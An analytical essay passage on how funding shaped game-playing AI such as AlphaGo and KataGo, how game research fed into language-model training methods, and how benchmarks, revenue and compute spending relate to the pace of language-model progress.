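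By the end, the two men agreed that Go programs had improved suddenly. They disagreed about whether the same could happen in a field with heavy investment. AlphaGo cannot settle that question because Go did not have heavy investment.

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum raised the more basic objection that Christiano's rule depends on how one defines a "field." Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships. AlphaGo has the same ambiguity. Computer Go was neglected, but deep learning, which produced the jump, was crowded and well funded. Someone who defines the field after a jump can therefore explain the jump by calling the field small.

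Christiano replied that the argument would apply equally to solar panels or semiconductors, where surprises of this kind are rare. A new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and improves in public until it is better. He allowed one exception, a private project that puts in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, so that the steady improvement its staff see looks like a jump to everyone else.

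AlphaGo fits that exception rather well. In December 2014, DeepMind's network was competitive with a good Monte Carlo program without searching. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui ten months later, and DeepMind kept the result secret for another three months. Issawiki asks whether progress also jumped inside the company, and how good its second-best design was. DeepMind has not published enough of its failed attempts to answer this.

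The same commenter suggested that Christiano might have cause and effect reversed. A problem that offers many small, profitable improvements attracts more people than one that needs a rare large idea. The contrast between chess and Go before 2006 supports this. Funding and smooth progress may go together partly because the same kind of problem leads to both.

The objection is weaker if we set the boundary in advance by counting the people and money devoted to Go programs. By that measure Go was visibly neglected in 2013, and Christiano's rule would have identified it as a place where a jump was possible, though not when the jump would come. We also can't tell from one successful case how often the rule fails.

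### Cheaper copies

Later work shows how much of AlphaGo's cost came from being first. DeepMind's own follow-up, AlphaZero, was expensive. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after only eight hours of training, but it used thousands of TPUs.

*Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced a copy that anyone could use. Facebook had begun the project early that year, hoping that other researchers would find new applications. Using a single GPU, the program won all 14 of its games against four of the top 30 human players, and it later extended the record to 20–0. It also beat Leela Zero, the volunteers' program, by 198 games to 2. Facebook had first reported 200–0, but replayed the games after finding that it had given Leela Zero less time. Tian and colleagues (2019) wrote that most researchers could not obtain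 the computation needed to train AlphaZero.

According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), attempts to copy the original AlphaGo failed because few groups could get enough master games, and shared projects such as Leela Zero formed only after AlphaGo Zero had made those games unnecessary. This probably overstates the obstacle, since the makers of Zen, with new backing from the Japanese company Dwango, adopted AlphaGo's approach and beat the veteran champion Cho Chikun in one game in November 2016, almost a year before AlphaGo Zero.

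The largest reduction in computing power came from KataGo, which Wu wrote on his own while working at the trading firm Jane Street. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed Facebook's final network after 19 days on about 27 GPUs.

| Program | People | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, first two stages | 20 authors | 50 GPUs for five weeks, about 5 GPU-years |
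| AlphaZero (Go) | 13 authors | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 7 authors | About 74 GPU-years |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers | At least 10 times KataGo's |
| KataGo, first main run | 1 author | About 1.4 GPU-years |

The chips differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable, and the number of authors on a paper is only a rough guide to the size of the team. ELF OpenGo and KataGo can be compared more directly because they used the same model of GPU, and KataGo needed about a fiftieth of the computation.

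Wu obtained this saving from many modest ideas. One was to vary the depth of search during self-play. A network needs many finished games to learn who is winning, but deep searches to learn good moves. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and learned only from the deep searches. Another idea was to train the network to predict who would own each point of the board at the end. A loss alone shows only that something went wrong during the game, while the ownership map shows which area the network misjudged.

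Wu tested the ideas by removing them one at a time and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Idea removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times |
| Combining information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Varying the depth of search | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
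| Forcing some exploration, then removing its traces from the training data | 1.25 times |

These factors multiply to about 9.1. Wu thought the true effect was larger, because the tests lasted only two days and several ideas helped more as training went on. He attributed part of the remaining difference to how the programs were built. The four ideas that do not depend on Go account for a factor of about 3.6 and the other two for about 2.6, so more than half of the measured saving could carry over to other problems.

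According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times the 513 used for the first run and more than half of what Facebook had used. Better methods reduced the compute needed to reach a given strength, and people then used more compute to reach greater strength.

### Did Google's money bring the result forward?

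By 2019, renting a GPU of the kind Wu used cost about $2.50 an hour. At that price, KataGo's first run would have cost about $31,000 and Facebook's run about $1.6 million. A university group or a determined amateur could have afforded KataGo's run, so building a superhuman Go program no longer required a sponsor like Google, if it ever had.

Wu's work shows only that DeepMind's result could be repeated with few resources. He started from DeepMind's published method and knew that it worked. In 2014 nobody knew whether a value network could judge Go positions, and a small team might have spent a year testing the idea without getting a useful result.

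Two rough calculations suggest how long programs might have taken to reach Lee Sedol's level without the sudden rise in resources. Brundage placed Lee at about 3,500 on DeepMind's scale, some 1,570 points above Crazy Stone. At the old rate of 200 points a year, programs would have needed about eight years from 2015. But progress had already sped up. Facebook's one or two researchers had gained two or three dan in a few months with neural networks, and the makers of Zen were also turning to them. If small teams had kept up even half of Facebook's pace, they might have reached Lee's level in two or three years.

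Google's money probably brought the result forward by two to eight years. The range is wide because nobody knows how soon a small team would have thought of the value network or had enough GPUs to train one. The estimate for IBM and Deep Blue is similar, at five to nine years. But IBM mainly paid to make a known method faster, while DeepMind published a new method that one person could improve fiftyfold within two years.

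### China's "Sputnik moment"

Funding can help produce a famous win, but the win may also persuade governments and companies to spend more. The best-known claim that this happened comes from Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned venture capitalist in Beijing. The Computer History Museum reports that he called Lee Sedol's defeat China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending on science in 1957. He argued that the defeat led China to put billions of dollars into AI research.

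The timing gives the claim some support. In July 2017, less than two months after Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Go is also far more prestigious in China than in the West, so a defeat at Go could have influenced people there whom Deep Blue's chess victory had not.

China was already developing AI policy before AlphaGo played a professional. In July 2015, three months before the secret match with Fan Hui, the State Council's "Internet Plus" policy named AI as one of eleven priority areas. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan under the same policy in May 2016. This was only two months after Lee's defeat, which is very little time for several ministries to agree on a plan from scratch. Companies had started even earlier. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened a deep learning institute in 2013.

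The official reaction to Ke Jie's match does not fit the story well either. Chinese media reportedly received orders not to show it live, although it took place in China. A government that wanted to use the defeat to rally support for AI would have had good reason to broadcast the match. Kai-Fu Lee also invests in Chinese AI companies, so he gains if people believe a national effort is behind them.

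AlphaGo may well have made the 2017 plan more ambitious, or easier to sell to officials who had never heard of deep learning. Drafts from before March 2016, or budgets from the years on either side, would show how much difference the match made. Without them, the safest reading is that the match sped up or expanded an existing policy.

AlphaGo's effect on Go itself is much easier to see. Tian and colleagues list five proprietary programs besides DeepMind's that used similar methods by early 2019, among them FineArt, Golaxy and DeepZen. Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind FineArt, also released an open program, PhoenixGo, and, according to Plaat, its trained network. Large companies had mostly ignored computer Go while the Ing Prize was on offer and nobody knew how to win it, but they entered the field once DeepMind had shown them what to build.

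## What game research contributed to language models

Money spent on Go clearly produced better Go programs, but it is harder to establish whether money spent on games also helped produce language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems.

Game programs that learned from the results of their own actions are more likely than chess programs to have contributed to language models. According to the Computer History Museum, chess programs were largely irrelevant to the rest of artificial intelligence by the time of Kasparov's defeat. Language models also don't use minimax, the search method those programs relied on.

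### From Atari to chatbots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train programs for tasks that nobody could score with a formula. They tested their method on Atari video games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a second network learned to predict their choices. It gave each clip a reward r, and its predicted chance that a person would prefer the first clip was

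exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, and Christiano and his colleagues noted the similarity to chess ratings. If the first reward is higher by 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73, which corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

Five years later OpenAI applied the procedure to its language model GPT-3. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank the model's answers, trained a reward network on the rankings, and trained the model to write answers that the network scored highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT.

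The rule that adjusted the model's weights had a similar history. Schulman and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. For each action the program took, let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one, and let A measure how much better the action turned out than expected. Training increases the average of

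min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is usually 0.2. If a good action is already 1.2 times as probable as before, making it more probable still earns nothing, so a few lucky results cannot change the program too much. OpenAI used this rule for ten months to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Ouyang and colleagues then used it on GPT-3. Christiano, Leike and Schulman were all among their co-authors.

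These two links are the best documented. Public money contributed to both, because researchers at the University of Alberta, including Michael Bowling of the poker group, had turned the Atari games into a standard test in 2013. But the simulated robots were about as useful to the researchers as the games, and the basic idea of making successful actions more probable is much older than either test.

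### What reasoning models kept and dropped

A reasoning model is a language model that learns to reason at length in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 but said little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek began with a language model that had already learned from text, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem. An answer with reward r then received the value

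A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets A = 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more probable, using the same clipping as in the Atari work. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and to 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

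DeepSeek therefore kept reinforcement learning with a definite result, much like a win or a loss. It dropped the value network because the group average already indicates what to expect. It also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's but abandoned it. A chess position offers about 35 moves, while a language model picks each word or part of a word from a list of roughly 100,000. Over two steps, that makes about 1,225 possibilities in chess and 10 billion in text. When DeepSeek limited the number of branches, the model got stuck on poor lines of reasoning. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a network to score unfinished answers. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reported strong results without tree search or a value network.

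Researchers kept using tree search for problems where a computer can check every step. Hubert and colleagues (2025) described DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language much as AlphaZero searches for moves. Thomas Hubert was also one of AlphaZero's main authors. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini that worked in ordinary language scored 35.

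Self-play has had a smaller role, since most questions put to a language model involve no opponent. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had a model write and solve its own programming problems, and checked the answers by running the code. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained small models against themselves on simple games, and found that practice at a three-card form of poker also improved their mathematics. The poker result is the most direct evidence that playing games can improve a language model, but it does not show that companies train their main models this way.

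### Hex and the value of thinking time

Reasoning models are better partly because they calculate more before answering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this test-time scaling and lists several forms, including longer deliberation, taking many samples and searching over partial solutions. Game programmers had known for decades that a program plays better with more time, but the question of how much training the extra time could replace was new.

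*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength changes with training compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Over most of the range between random and perfect play, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points.

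Jones then varied only the size of the tree search during play, from one position to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play, for the same playing strength, by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position. For example, a network with ten times the training compute could search about 10 positions per move and play as well as one that searched 150.

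The same trade-off would matter a great deal to a company that sells answers. Suppose that training a model costs 1 million units and each answer costs 15. Ten times the training would cost another 9 million units and reduce the cost of an answer to 1. The company would save 14 units per answer, so it would recover the cost of the extra training after 9,000,000/14, or about 640,000, answers. If it sold fewer, it would be cheaper to train the model less and run it longer on each answer.

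Jones published this three years before o1, but the study is weak evidence that language models owe the idea to games, because ideas were moving in both directions between the two fields. Jones had taken the general approach from research on language models, and credited the suggestion to compare the two kinds of compute to Jared Kaplan, who led a well-known study of how language models improve with scale.

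The figure of 15 may also be specific to Hex. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to some of Jones's results and accurately predicted the others, so the Hex results follow a regular curve. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that extra training compute helped considerably less in Connect Four and Pentago. If the benefit of training differs this much between board games, the exchange rate may not hold for language.

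The study also needed very little money. Jones used about 500 GPU-hours for training, with a grant from Survival & Flourishing, a philanthropic fund. That would cost about $1,250 even at $2.50 an hour, the 2019 price of a faster GPU. DeepMind had already paid for the expensive part, which was developing AlphaZero.

### People who changed fields

Noam Brown is the clearest example of a researcher who carried an idea from games to language models. After Libratus, he worked on other programs for poker and Diplomacy, a game of negotiation. When he joined OpenAI in 2023, he said he wanted to generalize the methods from those games. OpenAI lists him as a foundational contributor to o1. In an October 2024 talk, he said that 20 seconds of thought per hand had improved his poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

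Brown's retrospective account of where the idea came from is good evidence of what inspired him. It does not show that o1 would have come later without him, because many people at OpenAI worked on it and the company has not published how they arrived at the method.

Jakub Pachocki led research on OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, and also worked on language models at the same company. When OpenAI made him chief scientist in 2024, it credited him with leading both OpenAI Five and GPT-4. OpenAI probably learned how to run long training jobs on many machines from its large Dota 2 experiments. Ilya Sutskever's career is weaker evidence that game research contributed to language models. He co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper and later the GPT-3 paper, but he had made his name in image recognition and machine translation before he worked on Go, so his career is also evidence that those subjects contributed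 to language models.

Games may have attracted and trained these researchers, but people this able would probably have found other work in machine learning.

### What came from elsewhere

The central component of a language model, the transformer, came from machine translation. Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced this type of network at Google in *Attention Is All You Need*, and tested it by translating English into German and French. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares one word's query with the keys of all the words and turns the results into weights:

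weight of word j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The network then adds up the values of all the words, weighted by these proportions. In "the animal was tired, so it slept", the query for "it" can match the key for "animal" closely, so most of the sum for "it" comes from the value of "animal". DeepMind later used a transformer, a design from language research, in AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

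Language models are trained mostly to predict text, which requires huge amounts of text and many chips. Video game players financed the early development of GPUs, but they were paying for better graphics, not for programs that play games.

Reinforcement learning could not have replaced this stage. AlphaZero could start from random weights because even random moves eventually produce a winner, whereas random text never solves a competition problem. In DeepSeek's formula, if all the answers in a group are wrong, each reward equals the average, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek's method worked because its model could already solve 15.6 percent of the problems, an ability it gained from training on text.

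### Kaggle Game Arena

Games have also returned as public tests of language models. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025. Chessdom reported that OpenAI's o3 won the first exhibition, a chess tournament among eight models. Google DeepMind later announced the addition of poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies by talking (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

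*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and gives ratings for leading models of February 2026. In chess, a model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, but no list of legal moves. It loses if it gives four illegal moves in a row. The test therefore measures both how well a model plays and whether it can keep track of the board.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 1325 points, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so these ratings aren't comparable with human ones. The leader's 316-point advantage over o3 is clear, corresponding to an expected score of 0.86. The 28-point gap between the two Gemini models is much less conclusive. Each pair of models played 40 games, and if half were draws, the result of one match would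 have a standard error of about 39 points, which is larger than that gap. Google had promised over a hundred games for each pair in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

The poker test uses a method from earlier computer poker tournaments. Each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time, so that neither gains much from lucky cards. The 45 pairs play 900,000 hands in total.

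By November 2026 the main ranking covered ten games, which *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists as chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, a bargaining game, a word game and a coin game. Each game has equal weight, however many times the models have played it. The organizers stop scheduling matches between two models once their order is fairly certain, which cut the number of games played by about 62 percent.

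### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organization, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games. The score for each completed level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

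up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs four times as many actions scores 6.25 percent, and one that needs twice as many scores 25 percent. Because of the square, a model that halves its actions can quadruple its score, and some of the rise since March may reflect this.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Test software | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
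| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's | 0.50% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC Prize's | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure is from the foundation's revised paper; the launch version gave 0.37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two middle scores, 1.5 and 7.8 percent, are from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

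A harness is the software that shows the game to a model and sends the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model keep notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The 62.7 percent is the fairer figure for comparing companies. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two scores, although newer models had come out.

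Changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's score, but Astra was already 55 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol without that change. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore only partly right to attribute the higher score to the harness.

OpenAI had argued for such software in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It claimed a score of 38.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol with hidden reasoning preserved. That is nearly five times the official 7.8 percent, rather than the tripling in the title, so OpenAI probably compared it with a result on a different set of puzzles. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that are open to every customer but ruled out software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An experiment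 with Duke University supports his distinction. With handmade software, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game the software's makers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

### Research or advertising?

Game Arena looks more like advertising. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that its knockout tournaments are for "public communication" and base their own analysis on matches between every pair of models. The February events had livestreams with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and well-known poker players. Kelly calls the platform "independent" and announces Google's lead in chess and Werewolf in the same post. But Google published the rules and much of the software, and an OpenAI model won the first tournament, so the contest was not simply a display of Google's own products.

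Nobody needs a language model for strong chess, since Stockfish is free. No company has said it trains models for Game Arena, and one would do so only if it wanted the publicity or believed the skill would carry over to other tasks.

The case that ARC-AGI-3 directs research is stronger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private test that also uses puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It did well with familiar mechanics but scored below the older model when a game combined its rules in an unusual way. Training for one type of puzzle would produce this pattern, which recalls McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies. Anthropic has not explained the ARC-AGI-3 gain, so this explanation is a guess.

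OpenAI responded to its low score on the test by studying how its model remembered earlier moves, and that kind of memory is useful in any long task. In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI gave the 99.9 percent score on the same test more prominence than the 62.7 percent score.

### How strong each link is

Even if a method came from games, spending on games may not have made language models arrive sooner. Researchers could have developed the preference method using simulated robots, and OpenAI might have discovered the value of longer reasoning without poker. Except in the last row, the judgements below apply only to the links between game research and language models.

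| Link | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Established | The same method, with some of the same authors, on Atari games and then on GPT-3 |
| Clipped reinforcement learning | Established | OpenAI used it for Atari, Dota 2 and language models |
| Researchers bringing skills from games | Established for Brown and Pachocki | Their roles are public, but their effect on the pace is unknown |
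| Longer thinking as a lesson from games | Plausible | Brown's own account, without a published history of o1 |
| Jones's exchange rate applied to language | Unsupported | Even other board games respond differently to training compute |
| Tree search as the usual way to answer | Unsupported | DeepSeek tried it and dropped it; it survives in formal proofs |
| Transformers and training on text | Unsupported | They came from translation and language research |
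| Public contests directing training | Plausible for ARC-AGI-3, unsupported for Game Arena | Uneven gains on a private test, but no confirmation from Anthropic |
| Game spending making language models arrive sooner | Plausible | It paid for useful methods and experience, but other tests might have done the same |

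## Whether the same incentives explain the pace of language models

The same incentives could drive progress in both game-playing AI and language models, even if language models did not develop from work on games. Customers, companies, governments and rival researchers support language models today, much as they once supported chess and Go programs. The sums are now thousands of times larger, and incentives may also work differently when the product is useful.

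### Revenue that buys more compute

Most of Fidelity's customers bought weak chess computers, and its owner said that losing the world championship made no difference to his American sales. Buyers of language models seem to respond faster to quality. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's growth in the third quarter of 2026 to demand for its newer models and business products. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at $50 billion at the end of November. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast. The report's unnamed sources mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

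No maker of chess computers grew the way OpenAI has. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. The chess computer maker Fidelity had a turnover of $40 million in 1980. Axios's September 2026 figure for OpenAI, close to $70 billion, looks too high. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives quarterly revenue equal to $40 billion a year, which fits an annualized figure of $50 billion at the end of a growing quarter much better than $70 billion.

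A company can spend such revenue on training better models, which may then earn more. The best public accounts of this loop are in the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated spending on training and research.

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
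|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion | At least $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had $0.14 billion left after the cost of serving customers, so investors had to pay for nearly all its research computing. A year later it had $13.9 billion left, more than twice what it spent on computing for training, research and internal use. It still had to pay staff and the partners who resell Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter.

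OpenAI depends much more on investors than Anthropic does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so revenue covered slightly less than half of the company's costs. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion, which covered about 97 percent of its costs. The two companies count revenue differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

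The companies that build most of the data centers still rely largely on older businesses. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, close to the $725 billion they had planned in the spring. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion that quarter, or 13 percent as much.

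Most of the rest came from advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services, much as IBM paid for Deep Blue out of its computer business. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in cash, and they spent nearly all of it, $496.7 billion, on buildings and equipment, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish financial report. To keep raising their spending, they will need more revenue or more borrowing.

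Part of what Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic returns to them as sales, because they also sell it computing power. Anthropic has ordered far more computing than it can yet afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest agreements would cost an average of $103 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of $46 billion in the second quarter. Fidelity's owner wanted to be sure of selling 10,000 units before he mass-produced a chess computer, whereas Anthropic and its suppliers are basing much of their spending on revenue they expect from customers they do not have yet.

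### How the scale compares with Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Deep Blue cost IBM at least $1 million. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated that the computing for AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, on hardware worth up to $35 million that DeepMind also used for other projects. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on computing for training, research and internal use, nearly as much as the upper estimate for DeepMind's hardware.

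AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, was for a time the largest experiment in the field. It used 1,860 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, about twice as many. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, released in March 2023, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 operations would mean it used some 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

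OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest experiments had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Carey argued that this growth could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before the experiments became too expensive. He put the limit for private companies at $20 billion for one experiment, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year.

Growth in compute slowed long before anybody reached Carey's spending limit. At the old rate, a system released in March 2023 would have used nearly 400,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But the limit also rose. Amazon alone plans capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, though this pays for many experiments and for serving customers. The prospect of revenue made companies willing to spend more than ten times as much as before, whereas IBM, which sought publicity from chess, paid for one machine and then stopped.

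### What the extra money bought

Playing strength has no exact counterpart in language models. The nearest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, with which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If C is a model's capability and D is a test's difficulty, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

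where α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. This is the Elo formula with a test in place of the opponent. It lets Epoch AI compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models link them.

The index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. *Machine Learning Trends*, also from Epoch AI, gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the recent rate. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the recent rate is better supported than the claim that the pace nearly doubled.

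Spending grew much faster than the index, which kept rising in a straight line. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies' capital spending was about $250 billion in 2024, so it roughly tripled in two years. Similarly, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant gain of 242 points in chess ratings. If that pattern holds for language models, companies have to multiply their spending to keep the same pace.

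Better methods may explain the change of pace in 2024. Training compute for the largest models had been growing by about 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If it grew 4.5 times a year throughout, each tenfold increase in compute accompanied a gain of 12 points (8 / log₁₀ 4.5) before April 2024 and 23 points afterwards. The same growth in compute would then have produced almost twice the gain, which spending alone cannot explain.

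The timing suggests that reasoning models sped up progress. Since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, but the best score among models without reasoning has risen by only 6, according to Epoch AI. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning, because companies put most of their effort into reasoning models and had little reason to build the best possible model without it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found acceleration in three, "seemingly driven by reasoning models."

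The dates don't match exactly, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. The early models are hard to place exactly on the index, so the gap may mean little.

Reasoning also gave companies something new to spend money on. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. Suppose a company uses 99 units of compute to train a model to predict text and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 100 to 109 units, and another tenfold increase raises it to 199. The next raises it to 1,099, more than five times as much, so reinforcement learning can no longer grow tenfold without a large increase in total compute.

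*Improvements in 'reasoning' AI models may slow down soon, analysis finds* (Wiggers, 2025) reported Epoch AI's view that progress from reasoning models could slow within a year. The index does not yet show a slowdown, and in September 2026, some 16 months later, Epoch AI still described its rise as linear. Either the gains from reasoning models lasted longer than that or companies found other gains to replace them.

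### How fast the methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a new method needs to match an old result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI made an early estimate for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a guess in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

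| Estimate | Subject | Time for required compute to halve | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei | Current AI models | 6 months | 4 times |

Over two years, the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval gives about a 3-fold gain and the high end about a 28-fold gain. Amodei could see his company's unpublished work, but he did not show how he reached his figure.

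The efficiency estimates allow a rough comparison with chess. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and efficiency 2.8 times, better methods account for log 2.8 / (log 2.8 + log 4.5), or about 41 percent, of the combined growth. The uncertainty in the efficiency estimate puts this share between 28 and 53 percent, close to the range of a third to a half that Grace found for chess and other fields. Using a different method, Ho and colleagues attributed only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in performance to algorithms.

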